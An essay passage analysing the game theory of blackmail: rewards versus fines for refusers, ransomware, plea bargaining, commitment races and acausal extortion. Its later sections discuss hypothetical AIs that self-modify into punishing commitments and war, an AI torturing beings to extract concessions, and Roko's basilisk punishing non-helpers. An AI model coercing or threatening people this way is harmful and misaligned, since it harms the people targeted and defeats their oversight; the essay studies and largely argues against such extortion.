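They can profit from a *real* threat in this way only if the reward exceeds 101, because she loses 100 and he loses 1 if he publishes the secrets that matter. A reward between 90 and 101 therefore makes her refuse without making it profitable to stage a real threat. But the boss may be able to outbid it. He is 21 better off if she complies than if she refuses, and he could share this gain with her by paying her or asking for fewer favours. If he can pass on all of it, the reward has to exceed 111 to keep her refusing, and at that level the two of them would gain by staging a real threat, so no reward avoids both problems. A fine also has to exceed 111 if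 the boss can bargain like this, but it can be as large as the punisher likes, because nobody gains from being fined for giving in to a fake threat.

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov give a general example of how rewards draw in the wrong people. An enforcer judges correctly three times in four whether someone has followed a rule. Following the rule costs people anything from 0 to 1, and they gain 1/2 from taking part in the activity it governs. With a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule, a quarter of them take part and follow it, and the rest stay out. With a reward of 1 for following it, everyone takes part, but half of them break the rule and hope the enforcer won't notice. The reward doubles the number who follow the rule, but it also draws in people who break it.

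Penalties can deter even people who would have followed the rule, because the enforcer might punish them by mistake. In the example, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 keeps these people away. Similarly, a mayoral candidate who would refuse every threat might not run if the town has an error-prone compliance punisher.

The usual problem with fines, though, is that compliers who expect one hide what they did, whereas refusers who expect a reward come forward with evidence. Blackmail is especially easy to hide, because the boss and the mayor were already keeping a secret together. If the punisher finds out about only half of the mayors who comply, a fine of 95 costs a complier 47.5 on average. The punisher would have to raise the fine above 180 to make her refuse.

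If a mayor complies in secret, the boss can also threaten to tell the compliance punisher what she did. If the fine is 200, she may pay almost 200 to keep him quiet, far more than the original favours cost her. This gives her another reason to refuse at the start if she foresees it, but otherwise the punisher has helped the boss extort more from her.

Some enforcement agencies deal with concealment by sparing offenders who report themselves. A compliance punisher could do this too, but if he spares everyone who confesses, the mayor can comply, confess, and lose only the original 10.

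### Fighting back

The mayor has no reason to stop someone from paying her for refusing. If she hears that someone plans to hurt her for complying, she may hire a bodyguard, leave town or attack him first.

How much she would spend to get rid of the punisher depends on how much worse off he makes her. If her boss threatens her regardless, any fine above 90 takes her from −10 to −100, so she would spend up to 90. Raising the fine doesn't change this, because she can always avoid it by refusing the boss. The boss loses 21 when she refuses, so he would be happy to contribute too.

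With a reward of 95, the boss still loses 21 and may go after the rewarder. But the mayor is 5 better off than without the reward, so she wants the rewarder to keep operating.

### Agents that answer offers and ignore threats

A compliance punisher who wants to change the mayor's behaviour, and would rather not attack her, is himself threatening to hurt her unless she refuses the boss. A mayor who refuses all threats doesn't have to defy him by giving in to the boss, because refusing a threat only means acting as she would have acted without it. Without the punisher she would have refused the boss, so she still does, and she never pays the fine.

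She can accept the reward, because it is an offer. It doesn't change her answer to the boss, but she gets −5 instead of −100 if he threatens her anyway. The reward might also lead her to keep his letters as evidence, or to run for office in a town where the boss threatens everyone.

Yudkowsky recommends being this sort of agent. In a passage in the LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he argued that an agent gains from being able to respond to mutually beneficial trade offers, but not to threats. A rational agent should therefore do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. He made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. A compliance punisher is such an opponent, but would not punish a rock, because a rock never gives in.

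The compliance punisher can still hurt an agent that usually refuses threats but makes exceptions. Suppose the mayor faces a boss who would enjoy ruining her, and she pays him the 10 because she sees him as a hazard like bad weather. If she ignores the compliance punisher because he is making a threat, she ends up with −105, whereas refusing the boss would have left her with −100. A punisher who knew she would ignore him might not bother, but one who had already committed himself would attack. A reward of 95 would have led her to refuse the boss without giving in to anyone.

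She also has to work out which proposals are threats. In the LessWrong discussion *I ignore all threats of blackmail*, participants imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop in exchange for something. One participant held that one should refuse if the AI started the torture to extract a concession, but accept if it simply enjoyed torture, since the offer would then benefit both sides. Another agreed but pointed out that one might have to look arbitrarily far into the past, since the AI could have decided a billion years ago to enjoy torture in order to make its blackmail more effective. The same question arises when a compliance punisher says he just despises people who give in, because he may have cultivated his contempt for its effect on others.

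### When withholding a reward is a punishment

Some scholars think that rewards and penalties differ only in name. If the mayor has come to expect 95 for refusing, she loses it when she complies, so the rewarder has in effect fined her for complying. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov illustrate this view with energy conservation. Congress could tax every home and refund the tax to owners who save energy, or it could tax only the homes that waste it. The owners end up with the same amount of money either way, although the refund looks like a reward.

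A third party can disguise a fine on the mayor in the same way. Suppose he takes 95 from every mayor whom the boss threatens and returns it to those who refuse. He may call this a reward, but a mayor gets −100 if she refuses and −105 if she complies, as with the fine. Suppose instead that he gives 95 to every threatened mayor and takes it back from those who comply. Taking it back may look like punishment, but she gets −5 if she refuses and −10 if she complies, as with the reward.

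She therefore learns very little from the label and needs a baseline. The obvious one is what she would get if the boss made his threat and there were no third party, which is −10 for complying and −100 for refusing. Taking 95 from her and returning it only if she refuses makes compliance worse than the baseline and leaves refusal unchanged. Giving her 95 and reclaiming it if she complies makes refusal better and leaves compliance unchanged. Whatever the schemes are called, she ends up with 95 less under the first than under the second, whether she complies or refuses.

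The timing of a payment can matter even when the amounts are the same. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest use the term "annullable carrot" for a reward that people receive unless the payer catches them breaking the rule. If every mayor gets 95 on her first day in office and has to return it only if someone catches her complying, she no longer has to accept the −100 and then trust the rewarder to pay. But she keeps the money if she complies in secret, so she has a reason to hide her compliance, just as she would under a fine. The rewarder also has to pay mayors whom nobody ever threatens.

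The baseline is harder to agree on when the third party has been around for a long time. Suppose a fund has paid everyone who refused to give in for fifty years, and mayors consider the money when deciding whether to run for office. If the fund refuses to pay one of them because she once gave in over something small, she will say it is punishing her, while its trustees will say they have only declined to give her a gift.

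## Who would have a reason to punish those who comply?

Yudkowsky did not say why his anti-blackmailers attack people who have done nothing to them. An attack takes effort and may start a fight, so a compliance punisher needs a reason to make one. He may want to change how people respond to threats, or he may just hate people who give in.

### Punishing for a purpose and punishing out of hatred

A punisher who wants to change behaviour needs mayors who would comply with the crime boss if left alone but would refuse if they expected the punisher to attack. He can't dissuade anyone if every mayor would refuse anyway, or would comply no matter what he did to her. Like the blackmailers Yudkowsky described under Armstrong's list, he depends on a belief that somebody would give in.

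The punisher need not give up his role as soon as people stop complying. They may have stopped because they are afraid of him, just as a town may have few burglaries because it has police. Whether he still has a reason to continue depends on how many people would comply if he weren't there.

Anyone who punishes compliance also has to tell people what the punishment is for. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes that warn particular offenders in person, quotes the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins, who thought of a deterrent threat as a form of advertising. The review separates general deterrence, which works on people who see others punished, from special deterrence, which works on the person who was punished. Attacking a mayor who complied could deter in either way, but only if somebody knows the reason for the attack. If the attackers Yudkowsky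 describes never explained themselves, their victims would learn nothing about blackmail.

Someone who punishes compliers because he hates them doesn't need the punishment to deter anyone. He would attack a mayor who gave in to a threat even in secret, on her last day in office, and without having warned her. Like a punisher who wants to deter compliance, he would run out of victims if everyone refused, but he wouldn't count that as a success.

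*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, tentatively distinguishes between spending resources as a means to something else and spending them on what one wants for its own sake. Suppose two punishers each spend 5 units of effort on attacking the mayor. The first does it to make other people refuse, and he will stop if they don't. The second does it because he wants to hurt the mayor, so he carries on whether or not anyone changes their behaviour.

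### How one person's compliance harms others

The first punisher still needs a reason to care whether strangers comply. The most obvious reason, which Yudkowsky's remark leaves out, is that complying with a threat encourages threats against other people.

Suppose the boss in the mayor's game can't tell twenty mayors apart, and only one of them would comply. If he threatens them all, he gains 20 from her and loses 1 on each of the nineteen who refuse, which leaves him 1 ahead. The complier loses 10, and the other nineteen lose 100 each. If she would refuse too, he would lose 20 by threatening them all, so he would leave everyone alone. Any of the nineteen would therefore have a strong motive to make her refuse.

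Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, works in a similar way. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, write the criminals' profit when they charge everyone the same ransom as

(*p* − *c*) × *Q*(*p*) − *F*

where *p* is the ransom, *c* is the cost of handling each payment, *Q*(*p*) is the number of victims willing to pay that much, and *F* is the fixed cost of running the operation. With a ransom of $300 and a handling cost of $10, each payer contributes $290. If the fixed cost is $29,000, the criminals need more than a hundred payers to make a profit, however many computers they infect.

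Ransomware attackers don't need most victims to pay. If the number of payers falls in a straight line as the ransom rises, fewer than half of the victims will pay the most profitable ransom. The other victims can lose their files in an attack that was worth launching only because some victims would pay.

It is harder to say how much harm any one complier does. If two of the twenty mayors would comply, the boss gains 40 − 18 = 22. If one of them switches to refusing, the boss still gains 1, so he threatens everyone as before. The mayor who switched has lost another 90 and spared nobody. The two compliers together cause the harm to the other eighteen, but neither can prevent it alone. A punisher therefore achieves nothing unless he gets both to switch.

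The LessWrong discussion *Blackmail, continued* considered threats against whole groups, using plea bargaining in the United States as its example. Prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges to get them to plead guilty to something lesser. When someone occasionally refuses, the prosecutor makes an example of him with an absurdly harsh sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will refuse is still not safe, because if the prosecutor spared him, others might make the same announcement. One participant compared the typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everyone and seeks the harshest punishment for anyone who won't plead. The opening post concluded that even an agent following updateless decision theory must sometimes give in.

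Defendants who refuse to plead guilty when others give in are the most likely to want compliance punished. They receive the harsh sentences, which are worth imposing only because they frighten other defendants into pleading guilty.

*The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2010) describes another way one defendant's plea hurts the next. A prosecutor has the resources to try only a few of the people she threatens. If they all refused to plead, she would have to drop most of the charges or offer much lighter deals. But suppose the defendants know her order of priority, with murder at the top. The first defendant knows she would take him to trial, so he pleads. That leaves her the resources for a trial, so she can credibly threaten the second defendant, who also pleads, and so on down the list. Even if a plea were worth nothing to her in itself, it would leave her free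 to threaten someone else.

The other defendants therefore have a motive to punish anyone who pleads guilty, but few ways to do it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that defendants can't write an enforceable contract that penalises one of them for taking a deal. Gangs can retaliate against a member who testifies for the state, but a guilty plea is easier to hide. Defendants also might not gain in the long run if nobody pleaded guilty. The state might respond by paying for more trials, so Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar don't claim that plea bargaining is bad for defendants as a group.

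### When punishing compliance pays

Even a punisher with a good motive has to consider whether he would gain more than he loses. Suppose 100 people would comply if he did nothing, and he announces that he will punish everyone who complies. He gains 2 for each of them who switches to refusing and loses 5 for each person he punishes.

| People who switch | Gain | People he punishes | Cost | Net result |
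|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 | 200 | −80 |

The punisher breaks even when five in seven people switch, so he needs at least 72 of the 100 to switch. The boss needs only one complier in 21, but the punisher needs most people to do what he wants because he gains less from a success than he loses from a failure.

The punisher can do better by punishing fewer people. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends "dynamic concentration", an approach from Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy. The authorities warn potential offenders, then punish a few violators quickly and severely, so that the others expect the same. If 60 people switch and the punisher attacks only 10 of the remaining 40, he gains 120 and spends 50. But people may notice that most compliers go unpunished, so the warning has to be convincing enough,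 or the punishment severe enough, to keep the 60 from switching back.

The table assumes that every switch is worth the same to the punisher. That could be roughly true if there are many small threateners and a few of them stop making threats each time they lose a payer. It is false if one boss threatens all 100 people and can't tell them apart. With 80 refusers and 20 compliers, the boss gains 400 − 80 = 320, so he keeps threatening everyone, and the punisher has spent 100 without stopping any threats. The boss stops only when at least 96 people refuse.

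In that case, the punisher doesn't need everyone to refuse either. If 95 mayors already refuse, one more is enough, and the other four can keep complying without making threats profitable. A participant in *Blackmail, continued* suggested that a group in this position should work together to give an incentive to whoever would lose least by refusing. Here that would be the mayor with the mildest secrets. Punishing all five compliers would be wasteful, especially if the other four have terrible secrets and would comply anyway.

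The table also leaves out what happens to the people who switch. If the boss threatens the 80 refusers anyway, each loses 100 instead of 10, which adds up to 7,200 in extra losses. A punisher who claims to be protecting people from blackmail can't ignore these losses, though one who cares only about his own gain of 2 per person can.

### Is the punisher a threatener too?

A punisher who attacks mayors to make them refuse is himself making a threat. Whether that threat is also blackmail in Yudkowsky's sense depends on whether a mayor who refuses ends up better off than if the punisher had done nothing, which depends on the boss.

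If the boss is an unconditional threatener, a punisher who succeeds in making the mayor refuse leaves her at −100 instead of −10. He has spent resources to produce a response that makes her 90 worse off, so he is blackmailing her in Yudkowsky's sense, even though he wants her to stand up to a blackmailer.

With a conditional threatener, the punisher may benefit her. If the boss knows that the punisher would make her refuse, he leaves her alone, and she gets 0 instead of −10. The punisher then has the same effect as the hypnotist, and she might give as much as 10 to have him around.

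The same punisher, with the same policy, can therefore harm the mayor of one town and protect the mayor of the next. A mayor may not know which kind of boss she will face. If the punisher's warning is enough to make her refuse, it leaves her 90 worse off when the boss is unconditional and 10 better off when the boss is conditional. On average, she benefits only if fewer than one boss in ten is unconditional.

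Someone could object that this gives the boss too much credit. In the unconditional case, the mayor is at −10 without the punisher only because the boss has already threatened her, so both men have made her worse off than she would be in a town with neither of them. But the boss's guilt doesn't excuse the punisher. If the punisher can't stop the threat, and she would rather lose 10 than 100, he is adding to her suffering for other people's benefit and can't claim to be doing it for her, even if he thinks their safety is worth it.

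This makes it hard to settle the matter with a rule such as "don't respond to blackmail". *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues that such a rule leaves most of the hard work, sorting cases into blackmail and trade, to intuition. Here the mayor can't classify the punisher's case as either one until she knows what the boss would do if she refused.

### Acting against the threatener

Someone who wants fewer threats could punish the boss instead of the mayor. In the mayor's game, this takes a much smaller penalty. A fine has to exceed 90 to make a threatened mayor refuse, but a boss who expected to lose 21 for every threat wouldn't threaten even a mayor who was certain to comply. The mayor would then get 0, and nobody would have to persuade her to risk −100.

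Yudkowsky has suggested a rule of this kind. He imagined that children in his fictional society, dath ilan, would learn to "destroy all utility-function inverters", but not to invert the inverters' own utility functions. A utility function describes how much an agent values each possible outcome. An inverter sets out to bring about what someone else wants least, which gives him something to threaten that person with. Yudkowsky didn't want reality to fill up with such agents. The second half of his rule matters because someone who fought inverters by working out what *they* would hate most would be doing the same thing. A compliance punisher who looks for whatever the mayor dreads comes uncomfortably close to this, even though the mayor is the boss's victim.

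The rule is easier to follow when one can find and hurt the threatener. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues describe ransomware gangs that collect payments in bitcoin and launder the money through services that charge around 2.5%. The companies that pay them have registered offices and keep accounts. Much of the appeal of punishing compliance is probably that the complier is often the only party within reach. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) raises the question of whether organisations that pay should face penalties.

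Sometimes, though, authorities can reach the threateners themselves. In Operation Tovar, the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Europol and other agencies took down the network of hijacked computers that had spread the ransomware Cryptolocker. They also found a database listing about 500,000 victims, which led to a website where victims could recover their files, something that punishing those who paid could not have achieved. But other ransomware families followed, so taking down one group didn't remove the motive for the next.

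It may also be too late to deter a boss who has already bound himself. Someone would then have to stop him physically, perhaps by seizing the evidence before he can publish it. A known policy of ruining people who bind themselves this way could still deter others from doing so.

Reducing the harm from refusal can also help. *On the Economics of Ransomware* offers better backups as an alternative to penalising payment. A company that can restore its files loses little by refusing. If the mayor could reduce her loss from publication to 5, she would refuse a demand that meant losing 10, and nobody would need to threaten to punish her for complying.

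### Complying too rarely to make threats pay

A mayor can also give in sometimes without making threats profitable, as long as she does so less than one time in 21. If she complies at random one time in 25, he can expect 20 × 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.16 from a threat, so he should leave her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she averages −96.4, compared with −100 if she always refused.

That improvement is small, but it can be much larger in other games. Suppose two people can share $10. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky suggests that she accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so he would do better by asking for $5. The responder averages about $3.33, but would get nothing if she always refused. If he demands $9, she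 accepts with a probability just under 5/9, which again keeps his average below $5.

The mayor has to be so much stricter because the boss loses almost nothing when a threat fails. If he lost 100 instead of 1 by publishing her secrets, he would break even when she complied five times out of six. She could then give in four times out of five, and he would still lose 4 on average by threatening her. If he threatened her anyway, she would average −28 instead of −100.

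A punisher who attacks all compliance would attack this mayor most of the times the boss threatened her. Yet threatening people like her loses money, so she isn't funding threats against anyone. If a fine of 95 made her refuse every time, she would lose another 72 on average whenever the boss threatened her, and the boss already had no reason to threaten her under her old policy. Punishing all compliance is therefore too broad. At most, a punisher has a reason to punish people who comply *often enough* to make threats profitable.

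That standard would be difficult to apply. A punisher who sees a mayor give in once can't tell whether she does so one time in 25 or every time, and the boss may not be able to tell either. If all he hears is that she sometimes pays, he may well keep trying, however carefully she chose the probability. To deter him, she would have to make her policy public, and perhaps roll the dice in front of witnesses.

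The policy also has to cover the whole negotiation. Suppose a proposer demands $9, then offers an even split if that is rejected. If the responder treats the two proposals separately, he gets $9 about five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, for an average of about $7.22, so he profits from the unfair demand. To prevent this, she has to keep his average from the whole sequence below $5, which may mean refusing a fair offer that comes after an unfair one.

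Even a perfect record of what people did wouldn't always show who had given in. A doctor in Finland wrote in *Blackmail, continued* that patients' relatives often threatened him with complaints or bad press unless he sent a fairly healthy grandparent straight to a nursing home. He hadn't given in. But in a couple of cases he had made the decision that someone was demanding, because it agreed with his medical judgement, and he worried about the signal this sent. A compliance punisher who knew only about the threat and the decision would count him as a complier. To avoid punishment, he would have to deny patients care that he thought they needed.

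## Do possible punishers of compliance cancel out possible punishers of refusal?

If Yudkowsky's parity argument is right, a mayor who fears that someone will ruin her for refusing should also fear that someone will attack her for complying. Whether the two fears cancel out depends on how likely each danger is and how much it would hurt her.

### Putting the argument into numbers

Suppose the mayor must choose a policy before she knows whom she will meet in office. Let *q* be the chance that she meets an unconditional threatener and *c* the chance that she meets a conditional one. Let *a* be the chance that she meets a compliance punisher, who inflicts harm *h* on anyone who would comply, even if nobody has threatened them.

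If her policy is to comply, she loses 10 to either kind of threatener and *h* to the compliance punisher, so her average loss is 10*q* + 10*c* + *ha*. If her policy is to refuse, the conditional threatener leaves her alone and the compliance punisher has nothing against her. She then loses only to the unconditional threatener, and her average loss is 100*q*. Complying is therefore better only if

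90*q* > 10*c* + *ha*

Suppose that *q* is 0.01, *c* is 0.02 and *h* is 100.

| Chance of a compliance punisher | Average loss if she complies | Average loss if she refuses | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | comply |
| 0.007 | 1 | 1 | no difference |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 1 | refuse |

One chance in a hundred of meeting a compliance punisher is enough to change her policy. If 90*q* and *ha* are exactly equal, complying is better only if 10*c* is negative, which it never is. She should then refuse as long as there is any chance of meeting a conditional threatener. I think this is the best version of the parity argument. The strange agents cancel out, and refusal works against the ordinary blackmailer who remains, because he picks victims by how he expects them to respond.

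The two terms can differ even if the two kinds of agent are equally common. A compliance punisher who throws a brick through her window might do her 5 units of harm, and punishers like him would have to be 18 times as common as unconditional threateners to balance them. Punishers who could do 900 units of harm would need to be only a tenth as common.

A punisher who can't read a mayor's mind has to wait until she actually complies. With the numbers above, a mayor who would comply faces a threat only 3% of the time. If the punisher catches her with probability *s* each time she complies, her average loss to him is 100 × 0.03 × *s*, or 3*s*. Refusing is the better policy only if this loss exceeds 0.7, so he would have to catch her almost one in every four times she complies.

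The mayor won't know any of these chances exactly, but she only needs her average estimate of each. If she thinks *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02, she should treat it as 0.01 and refuse. She should still account for compliance punishers if she doesn't know whether they exist, but her uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that they are as common as unconditional threateners unless she knows equally little about both.

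Even a short record could upset this balance. Suppose the town's records cover 200 mayors. Bosses threatened two of them despite knowing that they would refuse, and nobody attacked any of them for being willing to comply. Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating a chance from few cases, adds one to the number of times an event occurred and two to the total number of cases. It puts *q* at 3/202, about 1.5%, and *a* at 1/202, about 0.5%. With *c* and *h* as before, 90*q* is about 1.34 and 10*c* + *ha* is about 0.70, so the mayor should comply.

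### Nuking a rock

Without such records, she has to ask who would have reason to threaten a known refuser. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone would. In the passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, he illustrated this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

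Yudkowsky's version has a third option, Nuke. If either player chooses it, both get −100. He supposes that the players are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. One player can then threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect himself. If she gives in, he gets 5 and she gets 0.

A rock with "Defect" written on it would have done better than she did. The threatener can't change what the rock does, so his best move is to defect too, and each of them gets 1. This is why Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. The agent can do better than the rock by cooperating with a partner who can be trusted to cooperate too.

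In May 2025, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* objected that a player could have a good reason to nuke a rock. Like the blackmailer Psy-Kosh described in 2012, the player would do it to show other victims that they had nothing to gain by turning themselves into rocks. According to the post, this turns the game into Hawk-Dove, in which a dove gives way to a hawk but two hawks do each other serious harm. The post asked whether logical decision theory (a collective name for the timeless, updateless and functional theories) would really recommend playing hawk against someone who plays hawk no matter what.

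The mayor's game shows when such a practice is worthwhile. If the boss threatens 100 mayors and ten refuse, he gains 20 from each of the other 90, for a total of 1,800.

| Cost of punishing one refuser | Profit if he punishes all ten | Refusal rate at which sparing refusers earns him the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,790 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 800 | 60% |

If the threatener loses 1 by punishing a refuser, he gains overall from punishing refusers when sparing them would raise the refusal rate above 10.5%. Even if he loses 100, he gains overall when sparing them would raise the rate above 60%. That could easily happen, because a mayor who knows that the threatener spares refusers has no reason to lose 10 by complying. The questioner is therefore right that someone can have a good reason to punish a target who will never respond.

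The nuclear game is much less favourable to him, because he loses far more in a nuclear war than he gains from a surrender. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 4 from each victim who surrenders and loses 101 on each rock he nukes, so he comes out ahead only if fewer than 4 in 105 of his opponents, about 3.8%, are rocks. If he could have had mutual cooperation with all of them instead, the limit falls to 2 in 105, about 1.9%.

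Someone who punishes refusal also needs an audience to deter. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described two people on a desert island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. Each can see what the other is disposed to do. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which ends his slavery. Parfit remarked that the slave-owner had foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore such a change. Parfit thought there was little risk of a new threat, since making one would clearly be worse for the slave-owner. This is plausible when there is nobody else on the island. But if the slave-owner had slaves on a hundred other islands and could blow up this one from a safe distance, he might well do so to keep the other slaves working.

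In Parfit's story, even a slave-owner without an audience is dangerous. He briefly forgets that his former slave ignores threats, repeats the old threat to get a coconut, and blows them both up when the man refuses. So someone who is normally a conditional threatener can add to *q* by mistake.

### Harm that follows from an earlier gamble

Someone can also end up threatening refusers because he committed before he knew whom he would meet. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone else's malice created their options. It describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating and give in to credible threats themselves. An agent that commits before it learns of the others' commitments can therefore control what the others do. This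 gives each agent a motive to commit early, when it has had little time to think.

Two such agents can do each other great harm even if neither plans to attack a refuser. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial general intelligences modify themselves to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. These are two standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, and they can give different answers. When the two meet many years later, each looks to the other like an unconditional threatener, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

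Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope, and suggested that an agent might have a firm rule against letting others exploit it. A commenter doubted that this would work reliably, since would-be exploiters might have firm rules of their own. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so nobody can exploit a rock, though someone may still do nasty things to it. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the nastiness could result from a commitment "made for ex ante benefits", meaning one that had looked worthwhile in advance, so the agent that made it was not being obviously dumb.

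The crime boss could easily be in this position. Suppose he binds himself before the election, when he thinks there is a 30% chance that the winner will comply. Seven times in ten, he ruins a mayor who was never going to give in, and loses 1 by doing it. Binding himself looks stupid afterwards in those cases, but it was a good bet when he made it, because his average payoff was 21 × 0.3 − 1 = 5.3.

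The same commenter thought that such commitments were probably rare, because an agent would need rather extreme values and little to lose. The boss has very little to lose. If he lost 100 instead of 1 by ruining a mayor, the same bet would lose him 64 on average. Kokotajlo added that a bully who expects to meet many agents with defences against exploitation has good reason not to commit himself. He would waste resources and get into fights, and the others might gang up on him before he started. But Kokotajlo was far from confident that such considerations were enough to solve the problem.

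A compliance punisher can gamble in the same way. He might commit to attacking compliers because he expects most of them to switch to refusing, and then meet one who doesn't. But he will probably need much better odds than the boss, because the boss collects what he demands, while a compliance punisher usually benefits only indirectly, from living in a world with fewer threats.

### When a rock stands in for other agents

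How an agent treats a rock can matter if other agents respond to that treatment. Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, has discussed a rock with "Cooperate" written on it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows logical decision theory defects against this rock and gets 5 instead of 3. But suppose only 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and the rock. An agent that defects against rocks then gets 5 from the rocks and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.4, while an agent that cooperates with all of them gets 3.

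With these payoffs, cooperating with the rock is worthwhile only if more than half of the agent's opponents judge it this way. Soares doubts that the universe contains many such judges. He also argues that an agent should weight them by how much they have to offer, not just count them.

Nothing the mayor does will change an unconditional threatener's behaviour. If nobody else hears about it, she saves 90 by paying him. But conditional threateners may take her payment as a sign that she would pay them too. Each further threat costs her 10, so the payment is a mistake if it brings more than nine of them. A single compliance punisher with *h* = 100 is also enough to make it a mistake. A few well-informed compliance punishers can therefore matter more than many who never find out what she did.

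### Rival gods

The parity argument resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's. Yudkowsky's compliance punishers play the same role as this rival god.

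The objection works well against Pascal's wager because the rewards are infinite. Any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a rival god with one chance in a trillion of existing counts for as much as Pascal's God. The critic doesn't have to show that the two gods are equally likely.

The mayor's losses are finite, so she can't dismiss unconditional threateners just by imagining their opposites. If *a* is 0.0001 and *h* is 100, then *ha* is 0.01 while 90*q* is 0.9, so she can ignore the compliance punisher. Yudkowsky therefore needed the stronger claim that there is no more reason to expect an unconditional threatener than its opposite.

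Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lies between these cases. A stranger offers Pascal a fantastically large but finite reward in return for his money. One LessWrong commenter answered that the stranger might be a malevolent magical being who will curse Pascal for paying. The commenter argued that Pascal should think this at least as likely as the stranger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out. Someone who knows more about the stranger could dispute this claim about probabilities.

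### The dispute over acausal extortion

People on LessWrong have had the same argument about threats that nobody has sent. *Is acausal extortion possible?* describes acausal trade as two agents simulating each other to predict what the other will do. In acausal extortion, one of them influences the other with a negative incentive. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. It can't send a threat back in time, so its targets have to work out what it would want and what it would do to them.

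In another LessWrong discussion, a worried participant asked for a clear argument that this kind of extortion doesn't work, one more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. Several people answered that opposite punishers cancel out. Two AIs might hate each other, and the second might torture anyone who had helped the first. Another AI might punish people for wasting time on such thoughts, and yet another might reward them with coupons for free ice cream. These participants argued that with so many possibilities, nobody can tell what a future extorter would want, so obeying one is pointless.

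The questioner replied that the possibilities aren't equally likely. An AI will probably want to exist, whatever else it wants, but it would need a more specific motive to punish people for helping some other AI. More people have heard of the basilisk than of its opposite, so more people might respond to it. The questioner compared this to playing against a very strong chess program. We can't predict its exact moves, but we can still reasonably expect it to usually give up a pawn rather than a queen.

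A participant on the other side gave a good answer to the point about wanting to exist. Making one future AI more likely makes others less likely, so for every AI that gains from someone's help, another loses. The questioner suggested that a slightly different AI might see itself as almost the same being and so not mind. The participant replied that an AI would then have no reason to threaten anyone over such a slight difference. Rival AIs would therefore have opposing motives, but those motives might not be equally strong, and the AIs might not act on them.

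Even if the two dangers are nearly equal, a small difference between them matters when the punishments are enormous. Suppose that punishers of refusal and punishers of compliance would both inflict a loss of 1,000,000, and that complying with an extorter costs 10. If *q* is 0.001 and *a* is 0.0009, complying leaves the target better off by about 100 on average. If *a* is instead 0.0011, she does better by refusing, by about the same amount. Nobody can estimate the chances of such AIs that precisely, so the claim that they cancel out can't do much to reassure someone who thinks one side is even slightly more likely.

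A more useful question is whether these AIs belong in *q* at all. An AI that would punish people only because it expects the prospect to make them help is a conditional threatener, and a policy of refusal removes its reason to punish. One participant said that whether acausal extortion works has no objective answer, because people choose whether to act on such thoughts and create the incentive by acting on them. Another argued that few people would spend much time and money helping imaginary extorters, so extorters have little to gain. The questioner wondered whether everyone has this choice, and feared having already thought about the subject deeply enough to become a target.

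There is also reason to doubt that the AI would carry out the punishment, because by the time it exists, people have already helped it or failed to. It would do best if they had expected punishment and it then didn't punish them. One participant argued that humans can't model a superintelligence nearly well enough to tell whether it would punish them or only let them think so, so it loses nothing by skipping the punishment. The questioner worried that a rough model might be enough. But the AI also lacks the audience that gave the questioner in the nuclear game a reason to nuke rocks, because the people it wanted to influence lived too early to see what it does.

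These arguments reduce the danger from refusing, so they don't depend on complying being equally dangerous. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* likewise holds that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans, for several reasons. It adds that if thinking about the subject were risky, that would be a reason to stop.

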